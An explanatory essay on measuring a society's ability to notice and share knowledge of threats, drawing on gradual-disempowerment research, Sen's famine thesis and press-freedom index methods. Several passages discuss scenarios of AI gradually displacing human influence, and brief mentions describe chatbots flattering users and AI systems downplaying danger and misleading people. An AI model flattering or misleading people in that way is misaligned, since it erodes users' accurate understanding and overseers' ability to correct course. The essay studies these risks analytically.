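# Measuring a society's collective epistemic capacity

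## What is a society's collective epistemic capacity, and what would a measure of it have to show?

A society's collective epistemic capacity is its ability to notice what is happening to it, make this public and keep it as shared knowledge. Statistical offices, newspapers, universities, courts and ordinary conversation all contribute to it, and it differs between countries and over time. It has become a concern in AI research because some researchers expect AI to take over the roles that give people influence, so gradually that people could lose much of that influence before their society noticed.

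No one can observe collective epistemic capacity directly. Governments, research projects and polling organisations publish figures that might serve as proxies for parts of it, such as press freedom scores, ratings of access to information, tests of civic knowledge and surveys of what people know about AI. Whether any of these is adequate depends on what exactly it is supposed to measure.

### Sensing, circulation and uptake

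Suppose lead starts to leach from old pipes into a town's drinking water. Lead has no taste or colour, so at first nobody knows. Sensing happens when a person or institution detects the change, as when a technician at the water utility finds lead in samples from kitchen taps or a paediatrician finds too much of it in children's blood. Circulation happens when that finding reaches the public without anyone suppressing or losing it. For example, the utility posts a warning, or the paediatrician calls a reporter. Uptake happens when enough residents take in the finding for it to become shared knowledge. They stop drinking from the tap and can assume that their neighbours know too, so a public meeting about the pipes doesn't have to start by settling whether the water contains lead.

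Each step can fail while the others work. The utility may test only houses with new pipes. A manager may fail to pass on the result, or the local paper that would have printed it may have closed. The warning may go out in a language that half the town does not read, or reach people who stopped believing the utility years ago. Children in the town drink lead throughout the detection lag, which is the time between the first contamination and public knowledge of it.

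A town's knowledge is different from the sum of what its residents know. A hundred households can each suspect that the water is unsafe while the town as a whole knows nothing, and the town can also know something that hardly any resident could establish alone. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, treats justification, the good grounds that separate knowledge from a lucky guess, as something spread across a community. Residents don't need to understand a chemist's water test themselves if they have sound reasons to think the chemist reliable. Hila worries that large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, pass on reliable information without any grasp of its grounds, and that people who rely on them stop acquiring that grasp themselves. If everyone in a town, including the water utility, asked the same program whether the water was safe, the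 town could hold correct beliefs for years and have nobody left who could tell when the program went wrong.

The capacity is also separate from the will to act. If the council reads the report, accepts it and decides that new pipes cost too much, the town has noticed and communicated the danger, and its remaining problem is political. A measure that counted replaced pipes would combine the two.

### A loss that might go unnoticed

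Lead makes people ill, but the case that worries some AI researchers may have no such symptom. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argue that incremental progress in AI could end in catastrophe without any machine seeking power. They call this gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI takes over roles that people held. Most accounts of AI catastrophe instead involve a sudden loss of control, in which machines outmanoeuvre people or turn on them together.

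The argument starts from the observation that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and officials, and a culture that ruined the people who carried it would not have lasted. AI offers a more competitive alternative to people in almost all of these functions, from labour and decision-making to art and companionship. Each replacement can make sense to the firm or ministry that chooses it, but as institutions need people less, they face less pressure to look after them. Losses in one domain then spread to the others, since economic power shapes political decisions and cultural narratives, and cultural change alters how people vote and spend. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be effectively irreversible.

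Kulveit and colleagues warn that a society's loss of influence over its own institutions may subvert the mechanisms by which it corrects its mistakes, and that the harms may be hard to recognise. Elections, strikes, journalism and lawsuits all depend on people whose participation matters to someone. Meanwhile, incomes might rise, public services might improve and elections might be held on schedule, so these indicators would not reveal the loss. Kulveit and colleagues propose metrics of human influence as one response. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) describes a milder version of the problem, in which AI makes decisions more opaque and institutions process what the public tells them less faithfully.

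### Why some put this capacity first

A town has to know about the lead before it can choose between filters and new pipes. The same reasoning leads some researchers to place epistemic capacity upstream of other remedies for AI's risks: any law or treaty on AI needs people who have seen the problem and enough others who believe them. Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks*, make the general case. By epistemic risks they mean the ways in which AI could leave people, taken together, less able to get their beliefs right, to think soundly and to keep their sources of information in good order. They name three mechanisms by which AI could cause such a decline:

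- persuasion and manipulation, which can be deliberate, as in political propaganda, or unintended, as when a chatbot flatters its user;
- cognitive offloading, the habit of handing one's thinking to a machine, which may weaken the ability to do without it;
- feedback loops among people and AI systems that learn from each other's output, which narrow the range of ideas both draw on.

Yang and colleagues gather early evidence for each and expect the three to amplify one another. They conclude that humanity's ability to handle other risks, AI-related or not, may depend on how well its institutions maintain their epistemic capacity, and that the time to act may be before that capacity erodes. They also think AI could improve collective reasoning more than any earlier tool, though not by default.

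The research organisation Forethought argues in *AI for epistemics* that small early differences could compound in either direction, which is why an early decline would matter so much. People with good information and good tools for reasoning find it easier to recognise what would improve them further, while people with bad ones find it harder. Forethought's examples are the Scientific Revolution, for improvement, and cults that cut members off from the relatives who would question them, for decline. These examples don't show that the mechanism operates on whole countries in peacetime, and Forethought expects some self-correction. It also notes that an elite might keep an excellent understanding of events while everyone else's became badly distorted. In the terms used here, such a society would sense a great deal but circulate very little of it, which would be hard to capture in a single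 national figure.

### Which comes first, the decline or the disempowerment?

If a loss of epistemic capacity leads to other societal failures, it should come before them, and several accounts describe that order. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes AI producing text and images faster than fact-checkers and peer reviewers can verify them. No single AI product undermines shared knowledge in this account, but together they do, and disempowerment follows. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes a similar sequence in which the volume of information outgrows what people can check, so they rely on AI as an intermediary and lose influence as that reliance deepens.

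Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, considers government after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. The decline begins with a failure of attention, because information systems built to hold an audience make visible crises look more urgent than slow structural ones, but most of the damage comes later. Human deliberation looks inefficient next to software that decides at once, so institutions delegate, and officials who no longer make decisions lose the expertise to make them. Below a certain threshold, rebuilding that expertise takes more resources than any institution under pressure will commit, and from then on nobody can contest what the systems decide. Votes still take place and parliaments still pass budgets. Sahoo writes that this state "would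 be invisible because it would be gradual". In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards such as registers for contesting decisions. These figures are not based on the record of any real institution.

The decline may also have begun before AI had much effect on it. In the Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies, a test of adult skills, the share of American adults at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. Literacy is only one part of collective epistemic capacity, but a society that already reads less well may delegate to AI sooner and check less of AI's output.

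If capacity declines before influence does, a fall in the measure would be an early warning. If delegation causes the decline in capacity, the measure would fall when much of the influence had already gone. If the decline began before AI, a series starting in the 2020s would treat an already weakened society as the healthy baseline. Only long records of both capacity and influence could show which declined first, and the two declines may well reinforce each other.

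Other critics doubt that a society would fail to notice. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes that its author calls rough, argues that a gradual takeover by AI, unlike a sudden one, would give people years to study it as it unfolds and to respond better than they could today. Leaders would also have truthful AI advisers to tell them where they were heading, provided that developers had aligned AI, that is, made it pursue the aims people intend. The notes also sketch how this could go wrong, with people who profit from handing over control coming to prefer AI systems that play down the danger and ignoring rigorous studies showing that those systems mislead them. In that case sensing works, and circulation works up to a point, but uptake fails. Competition could also undermine the response. If one company tells its AI to win by any means and a rival insists that people stay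 in charge, the first may prevail, even if its managers understand what they are giving up.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, assume that societies will not reflect on their own condition, and leave little room for protest. Jedlička describes one of these scenarios, by Krook (2025), as a future in which AI comes to run society without people challenging it, and finds that Kulveit and colleagues discuss conflict only briefly, assuming that AI-equipped security forces would contain a revolt. Past protests suggest that people could resist: English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers struck over AI in 2023.

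Jedlička's objection is a good one against any scenario in which people simply watch, but it does less to show that they would notice this particular loss. Weavers who resisted the power loom could see it and knew whose wages it had cut. Such resistance starts from a grievance that people have already recognised and traced to a cause, so the objection holds to the extent that society's epistemic capacity is working. How well it is working could in principle be measured.

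### The vocabulary of measurement

Social scientists have a few terms for the ways a number can represent something that can't be observed directly. The town with the lead pipes can illustrate all of them.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | An observable quantity that stands for something nobody can observe directly | The number of water tests the utility publishes each year, as a sign of its openness |
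| Latent trait | An unobservable property that researchers estimate from ratings or answers | The openness itself, estimated from the ratings of ten local reporters |
| Composite index | A single score that weights and combines several indicators | A "water transparency score", half for published tests and half for prompt replies to residents |
| Validity | The degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to capture | A count of published tests has little validity if the utility tests only new houses |
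| Convergent validity | Agreement between different measures of the same thing | The reporters' ratings and the count of tests put twenty towns in the same order |
| Reliability | The degree to which repeated measurement of the same thing gives the same result | Two surveys a week apart find the same share of residents aware of the lead |

A measure can be reliable and still wrong. If the technician always runs the tap for five minutes before filling the bottle, the readings will be consistent but too low. Agreement between measures can also mislead. If the reporters base their ratings on the number of published tests, the ratings and the test count are not independent measures. This is a serious problem for measuring collective epistemic capacity, because there is no true value to check against and agreement is often the best evidence available. A composite index that averages sensing, circulation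 and uptake can hide a failure in one of them. The three form a chain, so excellent testing does not help residents if the results never leave the laboratory, yet the average would still give that town a respectable score.

### Four tests for a candidate measure

To show that a society could notice and communicate that humans were losing influence to AI, a measure of its collective epistemic capacity would have to change when that capacity itself changes, capture AI's role, stay comparable over time, and be updated often enough to keep up with AI.

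Measuring this capacity is hard because many of the obvious indicators are products of the capacity itself. A fall in news reports about bad water could equally mean that a town has fixed its pipes or that it has lost its newspaper. False alarms also count against a society. Jedlička gives the example of a bank run, in which customers wrongly believe that a bank is failing and bring it down by withdrawing their money. The belief spreads quickly and people accept it, so a measure based only on circulation and uptake would score the panic as a success.

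A society can also notice a change but misjudge AI's part in it. People may know that jobs are disappearing and blame trade, or blame AI for lay-offs caused by bad management. As Jedlička notes, the public reaction depends less on the true cause than on whom people hold responsible. A general measure of how well informed citizens are would not detect this kind of error. The problem is worse if *The AI Risk Spectrum* is right that the harm comes from the combined effect of many small uses, none of them newsworthy on its own.

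A measure is comparable over time if the same score represents the same conditions in different years. Survey questions about "AI" meant something different to respondents before chatbots than they do now. Expert ratings have a subtler weakness, because the experts live in the society they are rating. If their expectations gradually fall as its condition worsens, the score can stay the same.

How often to measure collective epistemic capacity depends on how fast it changes. On the timeline in Sahoo's simulations, a survey run every five years would produce three or four readings before the point of no return. The first would set a baseline and the second might be noise, leaving only one or two to identify a trend, publish it and persuade people that it was real.

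## Does a free press help a society notice its own emergencies?

Famines are a good historical test of whether a society can notice a disaster, because they take months to develop and a government that knows early can usually prevent most of the deaths. The economist Amartya Sen drew on them to make the best-known claim about the value of a free press. In *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), he writes that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. He found no exceptions among the famines of Ireland and India under British rule, the Soviet Union in the 1930s, China from 1958 to 1961, or Ethiopia and Somalia more recently. India in 1973 and Botswana and Zimbabwe in the early 1980s suffered terrible droughts or other natural disasters, but their elected governments kept people fed.

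### Information and pressure

Food supply doesn't explain the difference. Sen (1987) reports in *Food and Freedom* that in 1973 the Indian state of Maharashtra had little more than half as much cereal per head as the Sahel, the belt of Africa south of the Sahara where famine was under way. India's relief system employs people who have lost their incomes and pays them wages, often in cash, so that they can buy food. Because famine mostly kills the very poor, a poor country can easily afford this kind of relief, but it is hard to get a government to start it in time.

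Newspapers could help by telling the government about conditions in distant districts, or by making it politically dangerous to do nothing. The Bengal famine of 1943 shows how little information may achieve without political pressure. Colonial officials had Famine Codes, manuals from the 1880s that described the signs of a coming famine and the relief to provide. As Sen recounts, Governor Rutherford explained in an internal message that he had not declared a famine because doing so would have obliged him to provide that relief. About three million people died. Sen argues that the codes lacked a political trigger, which opposition parties and a relatively free press supplied after independence in 1947.

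Half of Sen's thesis is therefore about a government's will to act rather than a society's ability to notice emergencies. The two are hard to separate in practice, because voters can only punish neglect they know about. A country's success in preventing famine is evidence of both, so the press does not deserve all the credit.

In China, the government also had false information about the food supply. During the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign from late 1957 to transform farming and industry rapidly, local officials inflated their harvest figures to please him, and those whose villages were short of food were afraid to say so. By 1959 the leadership believed it had about 100 million tonnes more grain than existed. The state took 28% of that year's harvest, up from 17% or less before the campaign. Net grain exports rose from 1.9 million tonnes in 1957 to 4.2 million in 1959, and farmers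 sowed about a tenth less land with grain as yields fell. Yet the country as a whole still grew more in 1959 than its people needed to survive, so accurate figures could have saved a great many lives.

Estimates of the deaths in China's Great Leap Forward famine run from about 15 million to 30 million or more. The famine lasted three years without any public acknowledgement, and outsiders could only guess at its scale until the government released new population data in the early 1980s, a detection lag of about twenty years. Reviewing the disaster in 1962, Mao told officials that "without democracy you have no understanding of what is happening down below". Sen argued in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that even a fraction of that death toll in India would have caused an outcry in the newspapers and almost certainly brought down the government.

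The contrast is striking, but the two countries differed in much besides their newspapers. China had no free press, opposition parties or competitive elections, so we cannot tell from its famine which of these would have made the difference.

### Newspapers and relief in sixteen Indian states

*The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (Besley and Burgess, 2002) holds more of this constant by comparing the sixteen major Indian states from 1958 to 1992. It starts from a simple model of elections in which voters cannot directly see how hard a politician works for people struck by drought or flood, though the victims may notice some of this effort and others may read about it. In the model, some politicians always help, some never do, and opportunists help when it wins votes. Newspapers affect the opportunists, who work harder when more voters are likely to find out.

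To test this, Besley and Burgess estimated an equation for each state *i* and year *t*:

*g*ᵢₜ = αᵢ + βₜ + δ*s*ᵢₜ + γ(*s*ᵢₜ × *z*ᵢₜ) + φ*z*ᵢₜ + *u*ᵢₜ

Here *g* is the government's response, either the grain it distributed through the public system or its spending on disaster relief, both per head. The shock, *s*, is the state's food production or the flood damage to its crops. The main component of *z* is newspaper circulation, the number of copies per head on an average publishing day, alongside political and economic variables. αᵢ controls for lasting differences between states, βₜ controls for events that affected the whole country in a given year, and *u* is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient φ measures whether states with higher newspaper circulation do more in general, while γ, the more telling coefficient, measures whether they do more in response to the same shock.

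Both coefficients supported the model. A 1% rise in newspaper circulation went with 2.4% more public food distribution and 5.5% more spending on disaster relief. When food production fell by 10%, a state with median circulation distributed 1% more grain, and a state at the 75th percentile distributed 2.28% more. Higher turnout and closer competition between parties also went with stronger responses, as one would expect if politicians were reacting to voters. A state's income made no detectable difference.

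The response was small in absolute terms. At the average values for the sixteen states, a tenth of the harvest was about 22 kilograms of grain per person a year, while a 2.28% rise in public distribution was less than half a kilogram. States also helped in other ways, such as employment on public works, but the extra grain alone would not explain how India avoided famine.

Besley and Burgess give several reasons to doubt that something else, such as education, raised both newspaper sales and the quality of government. When they split circulation by language, only papers in regional languages had a detectable effect, not those in Hindi or English. If general social development explained the result, English-language circulation should have shown the effect too, whereas regional papers are the ones likely to cover a local drought and reach the people it harms. The result also held when they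 used only the variation in harvests caused by extreme rainfall.

Their last check uses newspaper ownership. Circulation was lower where political parties owned more of the titles, perhaps because readers trusted them less, and higher where societies and associations did. Besley and Burgess re-estimated the effect of circulation on relief using only the differences in circulation that ownership could predict, and found a larger effect. This method works as long as ownership affects relief only through circulation. But a state where parties own many newspapers may well have different politics, which could affect relief directly, so the check supports the causal case but does not prove it.

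The study's design limits what it can show about noticing emergencies in two ways. The shocks come from official statistics on harvests and floods, so the government presumably knew something about most of them already. The study is therefore a much better test of Sen's argument about political pressure than of whether newspapers tell governments things they don't know. It also measures how many people the press reached, not how free it was. A national press freedom score would have been the same for all sixteen states, although Kerala's average circulation per head was more than nine times Orissa's.

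### Hunger under elected governments

Critics of Sen have looked for famines in democracies, and much of the argument is about what counts as a famine or a democracy. *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, argues that newspapers in Robert Mugabe's Zimbabwe would still have reported a famine, unlike Burma's, even though the authorities harassed journalists and censored much of what they wrote. It also argues that Mugabe could not go on ruling if people didn't want him. By that standard, Zimbabwe was democratic enough to count, and Sen himself had listed it among the successes of the early 1980s. If defenders of the thesis could stop calling a country a democracy whenever its people starved, the thesis would be true by definition.

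India's record is weaker than the summary suggests. Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, re-examined the 1966–67 crisis in the state of Bihar and objected that Sen's argument rests partly on assumptions about human motivation rather than evidence. Massing (2003), in *Does Democracy Avert Famine?*, described families in drought-stricken Rajasthan and Orissa who were eating bark and grass, and reported that thousands might already have died.

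Dan Banik's *Starvation and India's Democracy* (2007) deals with Kalahandi, a district of Orissa where newspapers had reported starvation deaths for years. Politicians often replied by disputing the cause of death, and the hunger persisted. Circulation worked, and uptake largely did too, but no effective response followed.

Olivier Rubin, in *The Merits of Democracy in Famine Protection* (2009), adds two African cases. Malawi had held competitive elections since 1994, yet its people ran out of maize in 2002. Official estimates had exaggerated the cassava and sweet potato crop, which made the shortage look manageable, and the government had sold off its grain reserve. In Niger in 2005, an elected president, Mamadou Tandja, denied that his country had a famine, and large-scale foreign aid arrived only after television pictures of starving children were shown around the world.

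A defender of Sen can reply that these crises killed far fewer people than the famines on his list, and that both countries were young democracies whose newspapers reached few rural readers. This is a fair defence of the claim about "substantial" famines, but it gives less support to the idea that a free press makes a society notice emergencies in time. In Malawi, the error was in the harvest figures, which reporters had little means of checking.

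Alex de Waal, a researcher on famine in Africa, argued in *Famine Crimes* (1997) that politics matters more than information. In his view, people are safe from famine where there is a "political contract", meaning that they treat famine as a scandal that ends political careers, and neither newspapers nor early-warning systems can create such a contract by themselves. Sen's account of Bengal supports this view. The remaining disagreement is over how reliably elections and a free press produce the necessary pressure, and Kalahandi suggests they do so much less reliably for a poor, remote district than for a whole country.

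### Who detects a famine now?

Specialists now do much of the detection that reporters once did. The United States set up the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) about forty years ago to guide its foreign aid. The network's analysts combine satellite images, crop reports and market prices to forecast hunger in more than 30 countries, about eight months ahead according to Kent's report for CNN. Its record is good but uneven. De Waal told WYSU (2025), an American public radio station, that FEWS NET took the lead in identifying the famine in Sudan after the Sudanese government stopped cooperating with the United Nations' system. But FEWS NET largely missed the signs of a coming famine in South Sudan in 2020, and it issued and then withdrew an alert for Gaza in 2024.

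In early 2025 the service went offline when the Trump administration froze foreign aid, and a notice on its website said the maps were unavailable. It stayed offline for six months. The Center for Global Development's *The Famine Early Warning System is Back Online. Its Warnings Are Dire* noted that the forecasts, once restored, described continuing starvation in Sudan and its re-emergence in Gaza.

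NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026) describes a smaller gap that followed in the summer of 2026. Jeremy Konyndyk, a former American aid official, was flying to Somalia in early August when he found that the map showed only a grey outline of the country, with no forecast. Afghanistan and Yemen were also missing from the service's August outlook, and Gaza had been missing since the previous autumn. *Statement From Dr. Rajiv J. Shah, President of The Rockefeller Foundation* put the number of people in Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen expected to face a food crisis or worse that year at 38.1 million. The United States had cut its aid to all three countries, and Konyndyk suspected that officials did not want their own system to document the damage. The State Department cited shifting needs, priorities and costs, and told NPR on 31 August that reporting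 on the three countries would resume in September.

The American press was free throughout and reported both interruptions, and Konyndyk could spot the second because he knew what the map should contain. Other warning systems kept working, including the United Nations' classification system and the World Food Programme's hunger map. But governments often resist the word "famine" for fear of losing investment, and some can influence where the United Nations collects its data. FEWS NET avoids that weakness because it doesn't depend on the countries it covers, but it does depend on Washington. A society can thus have a free press and still lose one of its main means of detecting a danger, particularly when the people in danger don't vote for the government that pays for it.

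### What goes when a local newspaper closes

Famine is an extreme case, and local papers mostly cover more routine news. Studies of newspaper closures in the United States can show whether that routine coverage matters. *Financing Dies in Darkness?* (Gao, Lee and Murphy, 2020) compared counties that lost a newspaper with similar counties that had not. After a closure, municipal borrowing costs rose by 5 to 11 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), or $50,000 to $110,000 a year on $100 million of debt. Government wages and deficits also rose. The most likely explanation is that lenders charge more when nobody is watching how a town spends its money.

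Politicians also seem to face less competition after a newspaper closes. *The Cincinnati Post* closed at the end of 2007, when it sold only about 27,000 copies a day and had a larger rival. Schulhofer-Wohl and Garrido (2013), in *Do Newspapers Matter?*, found that in the Kentucky suburbs where the *Post* had been strongest, fewer candidates ran for local office after the closure, incumbents became more likely to win and turnout fell. The owners had set the closing date thirty years earlier, so a sudden local decline is unlikely to have caused both the closure and the changes in voting. The estimates are imprecise, though, and most of the effects faded within three years.

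Snyder and Strömberg (2010), in *Press Coverage and Political Accountability*, studied members of the US Congress. Some districts match the area a newspaper serves, so its editors have reason to follow the local member, while other districts straddle several such areas and get less coverage. Voters in the poorly covered districts were less able to name their representative. Their representatives testified less often at congressional hearings, and the districts received less federal money.

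These effects are modest, but they show that a press can evidently do some good on slow, undramatic matters. The losses were also hard to see from inside any one county. Researchers found them by comparing hundreds of bond issues and election results, which lenders and election officials had recorded for other purposes.

### The hunger that makes no news

Sen himself set out the most important limit on his thesis. In The New York Review of Books, he reported that at least a third of India's rural population regularly went to bed hungry, though the country had not had a major famine since independence. He wrote that India's political system tolerates malnutrition that is not acute so long as it happens "quietly", but does not tolerate famine, which cannot happen quietly.

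In the mid-1980s India's death rate was 12 per thousand and China's was 7. Sen estimated that this difference amounted to 3.8 million extra deaths in India in 1985, an ordinary year. He put the toll of the whole Chinese famine at 29.5 million. At the 1985 rate, India's extra deaths would equal that toll about every eight years. Poor health care accounts for part of the difference, so not all of these people died of hunger. But by 1985 life expectancy had reached 69 years in China, which had no free press, and only 56 in India, which had one. Using press freedom to predict which country would deal better with slow deprivation would therefore have given the wrong answer.

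One explanation is that chronic hunger has no event for a reporter to cover. Reporters can write about a starving village, but a slightly higher death rate across a whole state shows up mainly in statistics. The press therefore depends on someone collecting those statistics, and collection can lapse. Drèze (2013), in *India*, pointed out that the country had carried out no comprehensive nutrition survey since 2005–06, even though that survey had found no significant progress in the previous seven years.

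Sen's other explanation is about power. He argued that India's elite would not tolerate a famine but gave low priority to the quiet hunger of landless labourers. Similarly, Drèze argues in *Democracy & the Right to Food* that India's constitution was meant to join political democracy to economic democracy, but that this ambition faded soon after independence.

India did have statistics on its falling ratio of women to men. The census recorded a decline from about 97 women per hundred men in 1901 to 93.5 in 1981, as men gained more than women from modern medicine. Yet when Sen wrote in 1982, the inequality behind the decline had still not become a major political issue.

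The public sometimes notices slow change. Sen credits open discussion with much of the fall in birth rates in India's more literate states. In Kerala the average number of children per woman fell to 1.7, below China's 1.9, without coercion, as people came to think of a happy family as a small one. Kerala also had the country's highest newspaper circulation, but we can't separate the newspapers' contribution from the effects of high literacy and women's education. Birth rates were also well suited to public discussion, because every couple could see how the question applied to them and act on it without waiting for the government.

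Gradual disempowerment looks more like chronic undernutrition than famine. A free press would probably report a dramatic failure of an AI system or a sudden wave of lay-offs. It would have more trouble covering a ministry whose officials approve a slightly larger share of automated recommendations each year, because no single event marks the change. Famine also has agreed thresholds for food shortage, malnutrition and deaths, which let experts declare a famine and newspapers report it. There is no comparable agreed threshold for the loss of human influence.

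The political pressure in Sen's account would weaken too. In Besley and Burgess's model, an opportunistic politician helps flood victims because their votes can decide an election. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that governments will come to need their people less, voters may get less in return for their votes, even when everyone is well informed. A high level of press freedom would then be weak evidence that a society could notice this loss of influence, and weaker evidence that anyone in power would have to respond. Regular surveys could help a society notice, because each published figure gives newspapers an occasion to report a slow change. India's newspapers were free to report the nutrition survey of 2005–06, but by 2013 they still had no newer one to compare it with.

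## How are press freedom and media pluralism scored, and can the scores be trusted?

Sen considered India's press relatively free, and some of the best evidence that newspapers help in a crisis comes from Indian states. Yet India ranked 157th out of 180 countries and territories in the 2026 World Press Freedom Index, the best-known press freedom ranking. The two assessments cover different decades and are based on different ideas of freedom. Anyone using a press freedom score as an indicator of a society's epistemic capacity therefore needs to know what goes into it.

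### How Reporters Without Borders scores a country

Reporters Without Borders, a campaigning organisation based in Paris and known by its French initials, RSF, has published the index since 2002. RSF's *Methodische Hinweise zur Erstellung der Rangliste der Pressefreiheit* (2026), which describes the current method, defines press freedom as journalists' ability to select, produce and spread news in the public interest, free from political, economic, legal and social interference and from threats to their physical or mental safety.

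RSF uses a form of expert coding, sending a questionnaire in 25 languages to journalists, academics, human rights activists and other specialists. It also counts the abuses that journalists and news organisations suffered during the previous calendar year. If a war or a coup changes conditions before publication, RSF updates the data. It uses the answers and the count to calculate five scores for each country between 0 and 100, with 100 the freest. The country's overall score is the plain average of the five. Indian Printer and Publisher's *India slips in press freedom index again, ranks 157* (2026) gives India's figures, which illustrate the calculation.

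| Score | Questions | What the respondents rate | India, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 35 | Pressure on the media from the state and other political actors | 21.16 |
| Legal | 26 | Censorship, protection of sources, impunity for violence against journalists | 39.59 |
| Economic | 26 | Pressure from government policy, advertisers and owners | 32.63 |
| Sociocultural | 22 | Abuse of journalists over gender, class, ethnicity or religion; subjects they dare not cover | 33.65 |
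| Safety | 15, plus the count of abuses | Risk of injury, distress or professional harm | 32.77 |

The average is 31.96, India's published score. RSF calls a country's situation good from 85 points, satisfactory from 70, problematic from 55, difficult from 40 and very serious below 40. Because the score is an average, it can hide a failure in one area. A country with excellent laws can get a middling score even if its reporters are being murdered, though its press is not really moderately free.

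The count of abuses makes up a third of the safety score, through this formula:

abuse score = 100 ÷ (1 + *x*), where *x* = 0.15 × (*k*₁*n*₁ + *k*₂*n*₂ + …) ÷ log₁₀(population)

Each *n* is the number of abuses of one type, and each *k* is that type's weight. A murder has a weight of 100, a kidnapping or disappearance 50, an imprisonment between 25 and 50 depending on its length, and the ransacking of a newsroom 1. If RSF records no abuses, *x* is zero and the score is 100.

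Under the formula, the first serious abuse lowers a country's score much more than later ones do. In a country of 100 million people, one murder cuts the abuse score from 100 to about 35, and nine more cut it to 5. Since the abuse score makes up a fifteenth of the overall score, the first murder lowers the overall score by 4.3 points and the next nine together lower it by 2. This is one reason Palestine could rank one place above India, although RSF (2026) counts more than 220 journalists killed in Gaza since October 2023.

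The abuse score adjusts only slightly for population. With one murder each, a country of a million people scores 29 and a country of a billion scores 38. India could fairly object to so small an adjustment, but a larger one wouldn't lift it out of the lowest band, because even a perfect abuse score would add at most 6.7 points to its total.

### Ranks, scores and the redesign of 2022

A country can rise in the ranking with almost no change in its own score, because its rank also depends on how other countries score. RSF's *Rangliste der Pressefreiheit 2025* (2025) placed Madagascar 113th with 50.80 points. RSF's *Rangliste der Pressefreiheit 2026* (2026) placed it 103rd, though its score had risen only to 50.95. Niger, Ecuador and Tanzania, all ahead of Madagascar in 2025, had fallen below it.

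Scores are safer to compare than ranks as long as the method stays the same, but it has changed several times. RSF (2007) used a questionnaire with 50 criteria. In 2015 the best possible score was 0 and the worst was 100, according to DW Akademie, the training arm of Germany's international broadcaster. Until 2021 RSF rated countries in seven categories, including pluralism, transparency and infrastructure. In 2022 it replaced these with the present five, rewrote the questionnaire and introduced the current abuse formula.

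Greece fell from 70th to 108th in RSF's World Press Freedom Index between the 2021 and 2022 editions. RSF changed its method between the two, so we can't tell from the ranking how much of the fall was due to changes in Greece. RSF (2022) advised care in comparing the two years. The method has changed slightly since then. RSF's *Méthodologie détaillée du Classement mondial de la liberté de la presse* (2022) lists 117 questions and sub-questions, and the 2026 version has 124.

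### What the 2026 index found

The most widely quoted result of the 2026 index compares years before and after this break. According to RSF, 52.2% of countries and territories are now in the two lowest bands, "difficult" and "very serious", compared with 13.7% in 2002. The questionnaire, the categories and the formula all changed in between. The set of countries must have changed too, because no whole number of countries out of 180 comes to 13.7%.

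The year 2022 is a fairer starting point because it was the first year of the current method. RSF's scores put 70 of the 180 countries (39%) in the two lowest bands that year, 90 (exactly half) in 2025, and 94 in 2026. That is a steep decline for four years, and it doesn't depend on the 2002 figure. The "more than half for the first time" in most news reports reflects a net change of four countries since 2025.

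RSF also reports that the share of the world's people living in a country rated "good" fell from 20% in 2002 to less than 1% now. Only seven countries reached the 85 points needed for that rating in 2026, and the largest was the Netherlands. If Germany, at 82.17, had scored three points higher, the share would have more than doubled. Statistics based on bands exaggerate small movements near a threshold and hide large ones within a band.

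Overall scores fell in 100 of the 180 countries (Euronews 2026), and legal scores fell in 110. RSF blames national security laws and abusive lawsuits, in democracies as well as dictatorships. The United States dropped seven places to 64th. Syria rose 36 places after the fall of Bashar al-Assad, and Niger fell 37. The index responds to sudden political change, which specialists filling in a questionnaire are least likely to miss.

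### Measuring risks to pluralism

A country could have no censors at all and still have one company owning most of its news outlets. The Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom (CMPF), a research centre at the European University Institute in Florence, looks for problems of this kind. CMPF's *Media Pluralism Monitor* divides them into four areas:

- fundamental protection, which includes press freedom and the safety of journalists;
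- market plurality, which includes ownership and the financial health of the media;
- political independence;
- social inclusiveness, or how far the media include the different groups in society.

More than 60 country experts supply about 200 variables per country, which CMPF combines into 20 indicators. The results are percentages of risk, so a high figure is bad, the reverse of RSF's current scale. Up to 2024, CMPF sorted the percentages into low, medium and high risk, each covering a third of the scale, so a country could move from 35% to 65% and remain at "medium". In 2025 CMPF switched to six levels, which makes such a shift easier to see. But a country's label can now differ between the 2024 and 2025 editions even if its percentage is unchanged, so the percentages are again the right figures to compare.

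The Monitor measures risk, so it may give earlier warning than a count of abuses. Ten years of ordinary mergers can concentrate ownership without anyone threatening a journalist, and market shares would show this while RSF's abuse score stayed at 100. But a risk score is a prediction, and it can be wrong. A country may lack a law on transparent ownership and still have a lively press, or have a model law that nobody enforces.

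CMPF published the 2026 edition on 29 June. Its 31 country reports all cover Europe and its surroundings, so they exclude the United States and China, where most of the leading AI developers are based.

### Why the indices agree

For many years researchers could also use a global press survey by Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties. It scored each country's legal, political and economic environment, also on a scale from 0 to 100, with low scores for the freest countries. A score up to 30 meant "free", 31 to 60 "partly free" and anything higher "not free". Freedom House has since discontinued the survey. *Freedom and the Media 2019 Methodology* (2019) describes a later Freedom House report that instead used data from *Freedom in the World*, the organisation's general survey of rights.

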